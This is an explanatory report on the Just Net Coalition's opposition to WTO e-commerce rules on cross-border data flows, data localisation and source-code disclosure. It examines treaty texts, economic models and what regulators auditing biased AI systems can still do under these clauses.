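# The Just Net Coalition's opposition to WTO e-commerce rules on data flows

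## Who is the Just Net Coalition, and what was it campaigning against?

The Just Net Coalition (JNC) is a global network of civil society organisations and individuals who work on internet governance, the rules and institutions that determine how the internet runs and whom it benefits. Since 2017 it has opposed negotiating e-commerce rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments agree on binding trade rules. It mainly objects to treaty clauses that would stop governments from restricting cross-border data flows, requiring companies to keep data inside the country, or demanding access to software source code. JNC argues that poorer countries need these powers to build their own digital and AI industries and to regulate foreign ones.

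The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2025), a Canadian think tank, describes the aim of the talks as a more open, predictable and trustworthy environment for digital trade. In 2024 the negotiators produced a text that contains none of the three clauses and is still not part of WTO law.

### The coalition

The Just Net Coalition (JNC) dates from a meeting in New Delhi on 14 and 15 February 2014. Its *Delhi meeting 2014* lists 49 attendees, 26 of them from India. The meeting cost $40,100. The National Internet Exchange of India gave $16,300, the Web We Want Initiative gave $12,000, and three organisations that now belong to the coalition paid the rest. The coalition states on its website that it "at present receives no funding" and relies on voluntary work. The statement is undated, so it is hard to know which years it covers. It also applies only to the network itself,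 and many of the members are organisations with their own staff and budgets.

Everyone who joins the coalition pledges agreement to the Delhi Declaration, which the participants adopted by acclamation. Its 23 principles start from the idea that the internet is a global commons. It says that email, web search and social networking should be available to all as public goods, and that personal data should belong to individuals and "social data" to the groups concerned. The right to make public policy for the internet "lies exclusively with those who legitimately and directly represent people". The founders therefore opposed letting corporations acquire formal political power in the name of multi-stakeholder governance, the model in which companies and campaigners take part alongside governments. The declaration doesn't address trade agreements, but it warns that the concentration of e-commerce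 in the global North threatens the tax revenues of the South, a concern that led readily to the coalition's opposition to WTO e-commerce rules.

Just Net Coalition's *JNC Members* lists 41 organisations and 38 individuals. The organisations include the Latin American news agency ALAI, the feminist network DAWN, the technology watchdog ETC Group and ActionAid. Several of the coalition's spokespeople come from IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group that describes itself as a founding member. Much of the public record of JNC's trade statements comes from the news service of another member, Third World Network, which does research and advocacy on development. Because the network is reporting on its own coalition, its reports are good evidence of what JNC said but much weaker evidence of how others received it. In Raja (2019), *E-com pluri-talks at WEF aimed at digital colonisation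 of South*, the news service reproduced one JNC statement in full but prefaced it with its own bracketed argument that the planned rules would be legally invalid.

### The WTO and its e-commerce talks

WTO treaties bind the governments that join them. A member that thinks another has broken a rule can bring a case. If it wins and the loser does not comply, it may retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. New rules need consensus, so in principle any one member can block them. Ministers make the larger decisions at ministerial conferences, held roughly every two years.

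WTO ministers first took up e-commerce at their May 1998 conference, where they promised to continue not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). Read broadly, this customs moratorium covers a downloaded film, but Indonesia has read it as covering only the transmission, not the film itself. The promise was temporary, and no member could bring a case over a breach because ministers had made it outside the treaties that WTO dispute settlement covers. It expired in March 2026, when ministers could not agree on another extension.

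In 1998, ministers also ordered a work programme in which four WTO bodies, responsible for goods, services, intellectual property and development, would examine how e-commerce fitted the existing rules. The programme did not call for negotiations, and none followed for almost twenty years. On paper, opponents could easily block new rules, since one government's objection was enough.

The Joint Statement Initiative (JSI) changed this. On 13 December 2017, at the ministerial conference in Buenos Aires, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2017) announced that the United States was joining 70 WTO members in "exploratory work" towards negotiations on e-commerce. On 25 January 2019, alongside the World Economic Forum in Davos, the participants declared that they intended to begin negotiations. Raja (2019), in *Seventy-five countries confirm "intention" to start e-com pluri-talks*,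 counted 75 participants, while a summary of the World Trade Organization (2019) document gives 76. The number later rose to 92, by Jose's count. Such talks are plurilateral, meaning that only some WTO members take part. The participants can agree on a text among themselves, but to make it part of WTO law they need the consensus of all members, including those that refused to take part.

JNC's objections centre on three of the rules that participants proposed:

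- A data-flow clause stops governments from restricting the transfer of data across borders, subject to exceptions.
- A localisation ban stops them from requiring companies to store or process data inside the country. A law that obliged banks to keep customer records on domestic servers, for instance, would need to fit one of the exceptions.
- A source-code clause stops them from requiring access to a program's source code, the instructions as programmers write them, as a condition of selling or using the program.

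All three were modelled on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States negotiated with eleven other Pacific countries and then abandoned in January 2017. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, traced the template to that agreement in an article on law professor Jane Kelsey's objections. The remaining countries kept the same text in their 2018 successor agreement, and according to TWAILR's *Digital Colonialism and the World Trade Organization*, it remained the basis for negotiations elsewhere. So the campaigners could read the wording they opposed before the WTO talks began, and some governments had already accepted it.

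### The campaign from 2017 to 2021

The first big protest was a joint letter to WTO members in October 2017. Scoop's *Community groups call for fairer trade rules at WTO meeting* (2017) reported that it was organised by Our World Is Not For Sale (OWINFS), a global network of trade campaigners separate from JNC. The letter, reproduced in Global Policy Forum's *Letter from CSOs about the Agenda of the WTO* (2017), gives the number of organisations behind it as 300. JNC, which signed, later put the number at 309. E-commerce was the first item in the letter, which also covered farm subsidies, fisheries and the regulation of services. The signatories wanted ministers to grant no negotiating mandate on e-commerce.

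JNC issued its own statement, *The Dangers of the E-Commerce Agenda in Trade Negotiations* (2017), on 7 December, days before the Buenos Aires conference. According to *CSOs highlight dangers of pursuing e-com agenda in trade talks* (Raja, 2017), the coalition rejected the data-flow clause, the localisation ban, and proposals that would stop governments from requiring foreign suppliers to have a local presence or from insisting on open source software in public contracts. At least half of the statement concerned secrecy and the choice of forum. The coalition listed development last among the dangers, after digital rights, privacy and public oversight.

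Argentina, which hosted the conference, revoked the accreditation of 63 civil society experts shortly before it began, according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *WTO Ministerials*. Argentina also deported Sally Burch of ALAI, who sits on JNC's steering committee.

By January 2019, shortly before the Davos announcement, JNC had made development its leading argument. In the first of two statements that month, it described the planned rules as "digital colonisation". It argued that free data flows would make data the property of whoever collects it, and that developing countries should "undertake digital industrialisation" by building domestic platforms, data resources and AI before opening themselves to global digital trade. Raja attributes this statement to a coalition of more than 35 organisations.

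The second, the Just Net Coalition's *The hypocrisy of the proposed Internet and data governance*, addressed the older complaint about process. Some of the states now seeking binding rules on matters such as spam and cybersecurity had long argued that governments should make no binding agreements on them, and that such discussions belonged in forums open to civil society.

Two joint texts from the same months, with a wider range of signatories, are easily mistaken for JNC's work. The *Statement from Civil Society Organizations Against E-commerce Rules* (2019) appeared on 25 January, the day of the Davos announcement. It does not identify a coordinator. JNC is not among the 18 organisations that first endorsed it, although three of its members are: IT for Change, DAWN and the Association for Proper Internet Governance.

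The *Civil Society Letter Against Digital Trade Rules in the World Trade Organization* (2019), dated 1 April, repeated much of the wording and drew 315 signatories from more than 90 countries. OWINFS coordinated that letter, as Down To Earth's *Don't hold digital trade talks in WTO* (2019) confirms, and JNC is signatory number 35. Both texts call for digital industrialisation, as JNC had some days before the first one. The texts don't show whether the drafters took the phrase from JNC, from IT for Change or from general use in development circles.

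JNC set out its alternative in its *Digital justice manifesto* (2019), which it launched in Berlin on 25 November, alongside the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum. The manifesto's sixteen principles never mention the WTO, but several are incompatible with the clauses under negotiation there. Principle 7 calls for data to be processed close to where it originates and for important data to be localised "in many cases". Principle 8 leaves the terms of cross-border flows to the "data-owning national community", and would keep data under the primary jurisdiction of its country of origin wherever it is stored.

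The coalition raised the trade talks again in July 2021, when it commented on a draft UN programme for the least developed countries. The Just Net Coalition (2021) criticised the draft for not calling for "complete rejection" of the plurilateral negotiations. It also asked that by 2031 at least a tenth of official aid to these countries go towards connectivity, platforms, data and AI infrastructure under their own control. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change presented the coalition's position to UN member states on 28 July.

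No later statement on trade in JNC's own name has been found. Its best-known members have continued their work, and much of what they do jointly now appears under the name of the Global Digital Justice Forum. The forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, a contribution to a UN agreement on digital cooperation, lists fifteen forum members, including JNC itself and five JNC member organisations, among them IT for Change, Third World Network and ALAI. The Delhi Declaration and the manifesto come first in its list of past work. Gurumurthy is the contact person for a submission the forum made in October 2025 (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2025). APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, reports that over 70 organisations have endorsed the forum's May 2025 call for "digital justice".

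The most active part of JNC now seems to work mainly through the forum. There is little evidence of whether the other thirty-odd organisations on JNC's list do the same, and nobody appears to have announced a merger. The forum's recent campaigning has concentrated on the UN's review of internet governance rather than the WTO.

### Whom did the campaign speak for?

The signatories of the October 2017 letter presented it as coming from "global civil society", and other people who worked on internet governance objected. The Internet Governance Project (2017), an American academic research group, replied that the signatories were mainly labour unions, with support from some environmental and church groups opposed to globalisation. The group accepted that unions had every right to be heard, but said they could not claim that consumers and the developing world opposed free digital trade, which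 many in civil society supported. It also pointed out that much of the letter had already appeared in an opinion article by Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington.

Richard Hill, who runs the Association for Proper Internet Governance and sits on JNC's steering committee, replied in the comments below the article. He wrote that he had signed the letter and had no association with unions, environmental groups or churches. He had defended the WTO against critics on the left until, in his view, it became an instrument of corporate lobbying. "I am not defending protectionism, I am combating corporatism," he wrote. He later cited bodies outside the campaign that had raised similar worries about trade negotiations, including BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations.

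The April 2019 letter names every signatory, which allows a partial check. Between forty and fifty of the 315 signatories are unions or union federations. The rest include farmers' and women's organisations, tax campaigners, digital rights groups from Latin America and a federation of small Indian businesses. "Primarily" unions is therefore wrong for that letter by number of organisations, though it may well be right by number of people represented, since the International Trade Union Confederation alone claims 207 million workers. No list of signatories could justify the phrase "global civil society" while groups like the Internet Governance Project disagreed.

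Opposition to the clauses did spread among digital rights groups. In January 2024, groups including Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticised the data-flow and source-code proposals in a joint letter that ARTICLE 19 (2024) published. They warned that such rules could weaken governments' ability to protect privacy and shield consumers from discrimination by AI systems. That view does not depend on JNC's further claim that a nation owns its data and should use it to build domestic industry.

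## Why does the coalition oppose free data flows and bans on data localisation?

JNC wants governments to control their countries' data because it sees data as the main resource of a digital economy. Its fullest explanation is the "digital colonisation" statement of January 2019, which Raja reproduced. In outline, the coalition argued that:

1. Whoever controls the main resource of an economy dominates it. In farming societies that resource was land and in industrial ones it was capital, later joined by intellectual property. Now it is data and the AI that companies build from it.
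2. If data may flow freely, it becomes the property of "whoever collects and hoards it", in practice a few companies such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba.
3. These companies turn the data into detailed, real-time knowledge of every sector.
4. Other countries come to depend on that knowledge, as if they had outsourced the "brains" of their economies.
5. Binding trade rules then forbid the remedies, such as requiring local ownership of data, a local office or the inspection of software.

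A clause allowing free data flows doesn't make anyone the owner of the data, so the step from free flows to ownership needs more argument. Pallavi Arora and Sukanya Thapliyal, writing in TWAILR, compared data to the raw cotton that Britain took from colonial India and sold back as cloth. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the cotton, a copy of the data can stay in India after the data is sent abroad.

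A company can refuse to share its copy of the data. The Just Net Coalition came closer to this problem in 2021, when it complained that data was "locked up in inaccessible corporate enclosures". This version of the argument is about jurisdiction, and it is more modest and easier to defend than the claim of colonisation. A government can more easily make a company share data, or answer for how it uses the data, when the servers are inside the country.

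In its 2019 statement, the coalition also attacked the promise that e-commerce would help small businesses in poor countries. It said that the big platforms take commissions of up to 40 per cent and use sellers' data to replace their products, and that open digital markets would expose local producers to cheap mass-produced goods, especially from China. These objections concern foreign platforms and import competition, and would apply almost equally if no data ever left the country.

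### What the coalition wanted instead

JNC proposed instead that developing countries pursue digital industrialisation before digital trade. The coalition accepted that scale matters in the digital economy, so it wanted these countries to work first with others at a similar stage.

The Digital Justice Manifesto of November 2019 says in its seventh and eighth principles that data should be processed near its origin and that cross-border flows should be decided nationally. These principles give the country of origin economic rights over data as well as the power to protect privacy. The Just Net Coalition also called for compulsory data sharing where appropriate, and for special rights for the people whose work produces the data, such as drivers on a taxi platform. It admitted that decentralising digital services could cause "some degree of immediate loss of efficiency".

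The two documents differ somewhat on who should benefit. The manifesto gives data to individuals and communities, while the earlier statement wanted local ownership of data "for nurturing domestic digital businesses". A domestic taxi platform can keep its drivers' data to itself just as a foreign one can. Keeping the data in the country helps the drivers only if the government also gives them rights over it, which requires a different kind of law.

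By July 2021 the coalition was asking for more than control of data. In its comments on the draft UN programme, it proposed changing the target of "adequate digital infrastructure" to "autonomous platform, data and AI infrastructure". It also wanted public funding for cloud services and data analysis, compulsory technology transfer in partnerships with private companies and, by 2025, an international regime that recognised national jurisdiction over data.

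### What the clauses forbid

Article 14.11 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership's *Electronic Commerce* chapter requires each government to allow cross-border transfers of information, including personal information, when a "covered person" (roughly, an investor or service supplier from a member country) needs them to conduct business. Article 14.13 bars governments from requiring a covered person to use or locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there.

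Both articles have the same exception. A government may depart from the rule to achieve "a legitimate public policy objective", a phrase the chapter doesn't define, if its measure passes two tests:

- The government must not apply it in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or to a disguised restriction on trade.
- It must not restrict transfers, or the location of computers, more than the objective requires.

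Legal scholars disagree about how much this exception protects. *The Legality of Data Residency Requirements*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls the version in Article 14.13 "loose". *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* argues that Canada's commitments under two such agreements could make its future data protection policies ineffective.

The chapter doesn't apply to government procurement or to information that a government holds. Financial institutions are not covered persons, so the treaty deals with banks separately.

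The WTO negotiators never settled on one version. A leaked WTO (2023) draft from November of that year contains three rival data-flow clauses:

- Australia, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and four others proposed a flat ban on restricting transfers, with an exception like the one above. The United States had backed the same wording in the August draft, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.
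- Brazil and China would have required governments to allow transfers "unless otherwise provided for under its laws or regulations". Any government could have legislated its way out of that.
- The European Union wanted to ban four specific kinds of restriction, most of them forms of localisation, while letting each government adopt whatever privacy safeguards it deemed appropriate.

Nigeria proposed an addition that would have met most of JNC's objection. It would have let developing countries adopt any measure they considered appropriate on data transfers or server location. If another government brought a case, the tribunal would have had to accept that the exemption applied.

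In 2019 JNC said that the planned rules "pre-empt all such possibilities" of national control. That was a fair, if overstated, description of the Trans-Pacific model, but some later proposals would have left developing countries almost entirely free to keep such control. The participants eventually dropped all of this wording. The issue still matters elsewhere because, as IISD notes, governments now make many of their digital trade rules in bilateral and regional agreements.

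### Would the exception save a data law?

A government might order ride-hailing companies to keep trip records on servers inside the country, forbid them to send copies abroad, and make them share the records with domestic start-ups. Under the Trans-Pacific text, the storage rule would breach Article 14.13 and the export ban would breach Article 14.11, so the government would have to justify both under the exception. Neither article forbids the sharing order, but a foreign company might challenge it under the treaty's investment or services chapters for favouring domestic firms.

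If the government's aim is privacy, that is clearly legitimate, since Article 14.8 of the same chapter requires every member to protect the personal information of e-commerce users. It would be harder for the government to show that it needs to go so far. A challenger would say that companies could encrypt the records, or send them only to countries with good privacy laws. The government might still win if it could show that such safeguards had failed. But it would struggle to justify giving passengers' travel histories to a dozen start-ups as a way of protecting their privacy.

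An industrial aim would probably fail to qualify for the exception. The government could argue that economic development is a legitimate objective, which the text doesn't rule out. But the sharing order would already give the start-ups the data, so the government would have to show why foreign companies must not have a copy too. The obvious answer, that the start-ups can't compete otherwise, comes very close to the restriction on trade that the exception excludes.

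Health records can be easier to protect. Kilic and Israel, in their analysis of the chapter, list health data collected by governments as an example of what it excludes. A public health service could therefore keep patient records in the country and license them to domestic researchers without needing the exception. The chapter would cover a private hospital chain's records unless the chain held them on the government's behalf.

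JNC was right that the clauses obstruct its programme, but they obstruct less of it than the 2019 statement implied. A government that accepted them could still buy from domestic firms and use its own data as it liked. It could also subsidise local developers without breaching the chapter's ban on discrimination against foreign digital products.

### Surveillance and the case for open trade

The most serious objection to localisation, raised by the Internet Governance Project in its reply to the civil society letter of October 2017, is that it gives authoritarian governments easier access to people's data. If localisation also cuts users off from foreign email and web services, it can put dissidents' lives at risk. The jurisdiction a government needs to regulate a platform also allows its police to demand the platform's records.

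Richard Hill of JNC's steering committee conceded in the comments that localisation can harm human rights, but said free data flows can too. Another commenter cited the American surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The reply was that the US National Security Agency breaks into systems all over the world, so security depends much more on technical protection than on where data is stored.

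Arora and Thapliyal proposed making the right to localise conditional on respect for privacy norms. That might work where courts are independent, but the Internet Governance Project's objection still holds for authoritarian countries, whose governments are the least likely to accept or keep to such a condition. The same difficulty applies to the JNC manifesto's demand for strong legal protection against abuse by the state as well as by companies.

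The Internet Governance Project also feared that localisation would speed up the break-up of the global internet. It gave examples of what happens when governments protect domestic firms and when they open markets. In 1997 South Africa gave its telephone company a five-year monopoly. Prices rose so high that subscription rates fell, and prices came down only after competitors with foreign backing entered the market. By contrast, developing and emerging economies increased their share of world trade in IT equipment between 1996 and 2015, after a WTO agreement removed most tariffs on it.

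Neither example involves restrictions on data, but both show that protected firms may charge more and improve less, a risk JNC has to address. The manifesto proposes breaking up data monopolies and governing essential platforms as public utilities. South Africa's telephone company was also a utility, so governing platforms this way may not be enough to prevent the problem.

Business groups made a narrower case. In the *Multi-Industry Statement on Cross-Border Data Transfers and Data Localization Disciplines* (2021), the software trade body BSA and 77 other associations asked the negotiators to limit "unnecessary or discriminatory" restrictions and to require every country to protect personal information. The signatories include carmakers, insurers and technology associations from Africa, Brazil and Mexico, so by 2021 support for data-flow rules extended beyond the large digital companies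 that, according to the letter ARTICLE 19 published, had asked for them. But the statement contains no figures, and calling restrictions "unnecessary" assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether they are needed. JNC thinks some are, because they would help a domestic industry to grow.

### What the economic models show

The most detailed estimates come from *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, produced with the WTO's secretariat. The researchers surveyed 85 firms in 32 economies in 2022. They then used trade statistics to estimate how much data restrictions add to the cost of exporting, and put both sets of results into a model of the world economy.

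In the model, rules on data affect the economy in three ways. They can raise the cost of trade, raise the cost of storing and managing data, and make customers more willing to buy because they trust that their data is safe. The table gives the estimated change in GDP if every economy adopted the same policy.

| Policy adopted everywhere | World GDP | GDP of low-income economies |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves only with case-by-case official approval | −4.5% | about −2.5% |
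| Data flows freely, with privacy safeguards | +1.8% | about +5% |
| No regulation of data flows | −0.9% | just under +0.5% |
| No localisation rules | +0.2% | over +1% |
| A copy of data must stay in the country, but data may also leave | close to zero | about +1% |

In the last row, low-income economies gain from a local-copy rule because many of them would be replacing stricter rules. The effect on the world as a whole is tiny, though the study's summary gives a loss of less than 0.1 per cent and its detailed results show a gain of 0.04 per cent.

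The heavy losses come from stopping data from leaving, which counts against national control of cross-border flows. But this also counts against Article 14.13, which forbids low-cost local-copy rules as well as costly bans on foreign storage, unless the exception applies. Australia co-sponsored the flat ban on restricting transfers, yet it requires companies to store certain electronic health records at home while allowing some access from abroad.

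OECD and WTO conclude that poorer countries' restrictions on data flows for industrial purposes "might be counterproductive", because they raise trade costs without increasing trust. But the study can't establish whether such a policy would work in the long run. It acknowledges that its model leaves out economies of scale and network effects, the tendency of a platform to become more useful as more people join it. These are the main reasons to think a protected platform might eventually compete without protection, so the model includes the costs of protection but omits most of the possible benefits.

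The questionnaire answers mostly reflect companies that already operate across borders, since three-quarters of the firms were large and 25 of the 85 were Japanese. A start-up hoping to obtain a foreign platform's data might have answered differently. The study's scenarios are presented as hypothetical, and its figures are best read as a rough guide to which policies cost more than others.

The evidence on JNC's side is thinner. Its 2021 submission quotes a warning from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, that most countries could become "exporters of raw data, and importers of value-added data products". This was a prediction about a risk, not a measurement. In December 2020, Kanth quoted an anonymous senior UNCTAD official who called the draft WTO text "very damaging" for developing countries. Kanth was writing for the news service of Third World Network, which is a member of JNC.

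One of the coalition's own figures supports the case for free data flows. JNC said in its submission that digitally delivered services made up about 16 per cent of the least developed countries' service exports, a share that had tripled between 2005 and 2018. It cited this as a reason to build domestic infrastructure. But a country that sells digital services abroad needs data to cross borders, and has a lot to lose if its customers' governments start restricting transfers.

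China is probably the coalition's best example. It restricts data exports and has large platforms of its own, and the 2019 statement treats it as further ahead than other developing countries. But it also has an enormous home market, so it is hard to tell how much its data rules contributed to its lead. A small, poor country couldn't copy that market, although JNC's idea of regional cooperation might partly make up for the difference.

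### From holding data to building AI

The weakest part of the 2019 argument is the assumption that a country that keeps its data can turn it into AI. Arora and Thapliyal, who share the coalition's view of the WTO, wrote that unprocessed data is "of negligible value" and that developing countries lack the infrastructure, technology and skilled workers to process it.

Generative AI has made this problem worse. The OECD and WTO note that generative models need more computing power and more advanced chips, and that website owners increasingly block the programs that collect material from the web. General-purpose language models learn largely from such material. A law that kept taxi records in the country would not give a domestic developer the text or chips needed to build such a model.

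Local data is more useful for narrower purposes, such as predicting traffic in a particular city or spotting disease in a regional crop. Developers can often do this by adapting an existing model, which takes far less computing power than training a new one. The coalition has a point here, since a local firm may need records that nobody else holds. But a sharing order would give the firm access to those records without an export ban. A ban could even hurt the firm if it relies on a model or computers abroad, because it couldn't send its data there for processing.

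JNC's 2021 proposals address the shortage of infrastructure more directly than its 2019 statement did. Most of the public investment JNC proposes in them would be lawful under both clauses. But a government that accepted the clauses would lose bargaining power, because it could no longer tell a foreign company to build a data centre in the country or lose access to the market. The strength of that threat depends on the size of the market. In the OECD and WTO questionnaire, 8 per cent of firms said that a local storage rule combined with an export ban would keep them out of some countries altogether.

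## Why does it oppose bans on source-code disclosure?

JNC objected to the source-code clause on two grounds. In 2017 it warned that loose wording might stop governments from buying open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. In 2019 it claimed that the rules would stop states from inspecting foreign companies' software and algorithms. It made both points briefly, so most of the detailed argument comes from its allies and legal scholars. Both groups applied the inspection point to biased AI, and the allies added that poorer countries would lose a way of acquiring technology.

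### What a regulator can learn from the code

Programmers write source code in languages such as Java or C++, and other software converts it into a form computers can run. Companies often sell only the converted form, which is very hard to read. An expert who has the source code can see how a program reaches its results and whether it does something its maker has concealed. Kristina Irion's *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) gives the example of the American academics who found the section of Volkswagen's code that cheated on diesel emissions tests.

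A regulator can also test a program from outside, for example by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the decisions. This black-box testing requires access to the system but not to its code. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, call it less rigorous than examining the system from inside, and warn that a poor audit can make people trust a bad system.

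The source code of a machine-learning system may not show why the system is biased. The code mostly sets out how to train and run the model, and what the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A lending model can have unremarkable code and still disfavour women because it learned from past lending decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes the general point that code alone often reveals little about an AI system until someone tests it in use. To find the cause of the bias, a regulator would probably need the weights and the training data.

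It is unclear whether a source-code clause also protects model weights. Irion found no definition of "source code" in the treaties she examined, and Jones and colleagues think the term could cover even training data. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which concerns American free-speech law, compares weights to the machine-readable form of a program, which a source-code clause would not obviously cover. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, published by the trade-compliance association ICPA, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible change to the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA).

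### Two versions of the clause

Under Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a government may not require access to source code, or its transfer, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software that belongs to someone from another member country. The same goes for products that contain the software. Software Freedom Law Center's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) sets out the limits:

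- The article covers only mass-market software, and not software used for critical infrastructure.
- Companies may still agree to source-code terms in commercial contracts.
- Governments may order a company to modify its code to comply with the law.
- Requirements connected with patents are unaffected.

*Cybersecurity and the TPP*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, predicted endless disputes over the first limit, because most mass-market software also runs on computers involved in critical infrastructure. The right to order modifications doesn't include a right to see the code, so a regulator could tell a company to correct a discriminatory program but might be unable to read the code to check the correction.

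The USMCA, concluded in 2018, has a broader ban and a clearer exception. Article 19.16 (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023) drops the limits on mass-market software and critical infrastructure. It also protects any algorithm "expressed in that source code", where an algorithm means a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. But a regulator or court may require a company to preserve its code and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. A footnote adds that code disclosed this way can remain a trade secret.

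The most detailed proposals in the WTO talks came from the CPTPP and USMCA, according to *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*. Irion lists Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Ukraine and the United States as supporters of a source-code clause in the talks, and China and some developing countries as opponents.

### Could governments still buy open-source software?

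In a 2017 statement that Raja reported, JNC warned that the proposed text "could perhaps be understood to prevent governments from procuring open source software". It said the negotiators might not have intended this and asked them to clarify the wording. Its main point was that secrecy had cut the negotiators off from people who understood software.

The Just Net Coalition's statement also objects to a ban on requiring open-source software in public contracts, which is a separate issue. A government that buys an open-source program doesn't force anyone to reveal code, because the code is already public. But if the government accepts only open-source bids, a company with a proprietary program must open its code to compete.

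The worry that trade rules might stop governments from requiring open-source software predated the WTO talks. Techdirt's *TISA Agreement Might Outlaw Governments From Mandating Open Source Software* (2015) raised it over a leaked draft of the Trade in Services Agreement, a separate negotiation. Two years before JNC's statement, the Software Freedom Law Center concluded that Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership could not affect what software governments acquire, because the e-commerce chapter excludes procurement. JNC had no assurance that a WTO text would include the same exclusion.

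Later treaties mostly did what JNC had asked, so what it feared did not happen. The UK-India agreement, whose text is in the UK government's *Digital Trade*, excludes procurement and exempts code that its owner supplies under an open-source licence. In *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, a brief on a planned digital agreement among Southeast Asian countries, Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025) found similar protection for open-source licences in Singapore's agreements with Australia and the UK.

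Sanchez-Graells (2022) argues in *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?* that a government buying a proprietary system can barely understand its algorithm without the source code. Jones and colleagues point out that the procurement exclusion may not help if a private contractor runs the public service, or if the algorithm comes from a company further up the supply chain.

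### Inspecting a foreign algorithm

In January 2019 JNC said that the planned rules would disallow inspection of global digital companies' "software and algorithms". That was too sweeping, because the USMCA text, finished the year before, expressly lets a regulator obtain code for an inspection. The claim fits the Trans-Pacific text better, since that text has no such exception.

In the OWINFS letter of April 2019 (available as CSO for FfD's *CSO Letter Digital Trade*, 2019), allied groups cited companies that use AI to hire and fire people and governments that use it in criminal sentencing. They wanted rules to hold such systems accountable for racial and gender bias, and said restrictions on access to code would hinder this.

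ARTICLE 19's January 2024 statement, *Consumer & Digital Rights Groups Call On Governments*, which IT for Change signed, focused on audits before a system goes on sale. The signatories also said the clause would prevent academics and consumer groups from investigating a bank's credit-scoring system. This overstates the clause's effect, because it binds only governments. A consumer group could still test any system it could access, but the government might be unable to make the company show the group its code.

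Suppose a foreign company wants to license a credit-scoring program to local banks. In one case, the regulator demands the source code before it allows the program into the market. In another, it lets the program in, then asks for the code after a rejected applicant complains of sex discrimination. The table shows the likely result under the two older texts and two newer ones.

| Agreement | Before the program goes on sale | During the investigation |
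|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | Barred for mass-market software, but not for a program made for one bank | Unclear |
| USMCA | Barred as a general requirement | Allowed, with safeguards |
| UK-India | Probably allowed for official checks | Allowed, with safeguards |
| India-EU | Doubtful | Allowed, with safeguards |

The result under the Trans-Pacific agreement is unclear in the second case because the article bars only demands that are a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. A request for evidence is not necessarily such a condition, but it looks more like a condition of use if the regulator can ban the program when the company refuses. The same analysis would apply to a hiring program that thousands of employers buy in the same form, which would more clearly count as mass-market software.

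Under the USMCA, whether a government can require a source-code review before a product is sold depends on the word "specific" in the treaty's exception. Irion reads the exception as allowing access only case by case, after a problem has arisen. On that reading, a law requiring every high-risk system to pass a code review would breach the treaty. A government could reply that examining one named product is specific enough, and that the text doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. That argument might work for a program the regulator had singled out for a reason, but it would be much harder to defend for a rule covering every seller.

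The UK-India text omits "specific" and lets designated conformity assessment bodies, which check products against official standards, demand code as well. Jones and colleagues read almost identical wording in the UK's agreement with Ukraine as covering checks before sale. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, thinks the UK-India version helps only after an incident. Jones and colleagues' reading is more convincing, since assessment bodies often check products before they reach the market. Kushe is more persuasive on the India-EU agreement, where the exceptions seem to depend on a case or proceeding already under way.

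None of these clauses stops a regulator from asking how many women a program rejects, or from running test applications through it. Irion argues that a law forcing companies to open their programming interfaces to outside testers could still breach them, because programmers write interfaces in source code too. That argument seems weak, because a tester who uses an interface sees the program's answers and not the code behind it. Even so, Jones and colleagues recommend excluding interfaces by name.

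The investigation exception therefore meets the objection about complaints, but only partly meets the one about prevention. Its coverage is least certain for private auditors, universities and consumer groups. That uncertainty matters more in a poor country, where the regulator may have no staff who can read the code and would need outside help. Jones and colleagues suggest that the exception cover any assessment "by or on behalf of" a regulator.

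There is some evidence that the clauses already constrain governments. Jones and colleagues, citing a Euractiv report, say that the EU narrowed its AI Act during drafting to stay consistent with its trade commitments. They also report that New Zealand stopped negotiating source-code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the Trans-Pacific version did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased algorithms.

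Much of this scholarship has links to the campaign. Irion's article received a $5,000 grant managed by Public Citizen, an American advocacy group. It also drew on a study she wrote for the German consumer federation, which later signed the January 2024 statement, and she is one of the eight contributors to the Jones brief. But Mahusin and Prilliadi, who want to keep a ban on forced disclosure, also recommend that treaties explicitly allow regulators to see code before a high-risk system goes on sale.

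### The case for keeping code secret

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023), more than forty American business associations defended the clause after their government had withdrawn its support. They wanted to protect code from "forced disclosure mandates that enable malicious cyberactivity". The letter doesn't explain the danger, but someone who can read the code can look for flaws to exploit, and every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal it. The April 2019 signatories argued the opposite, that secret code can escape oversight and leave users less safe. A controlled review with few copies would address much of both concerns.

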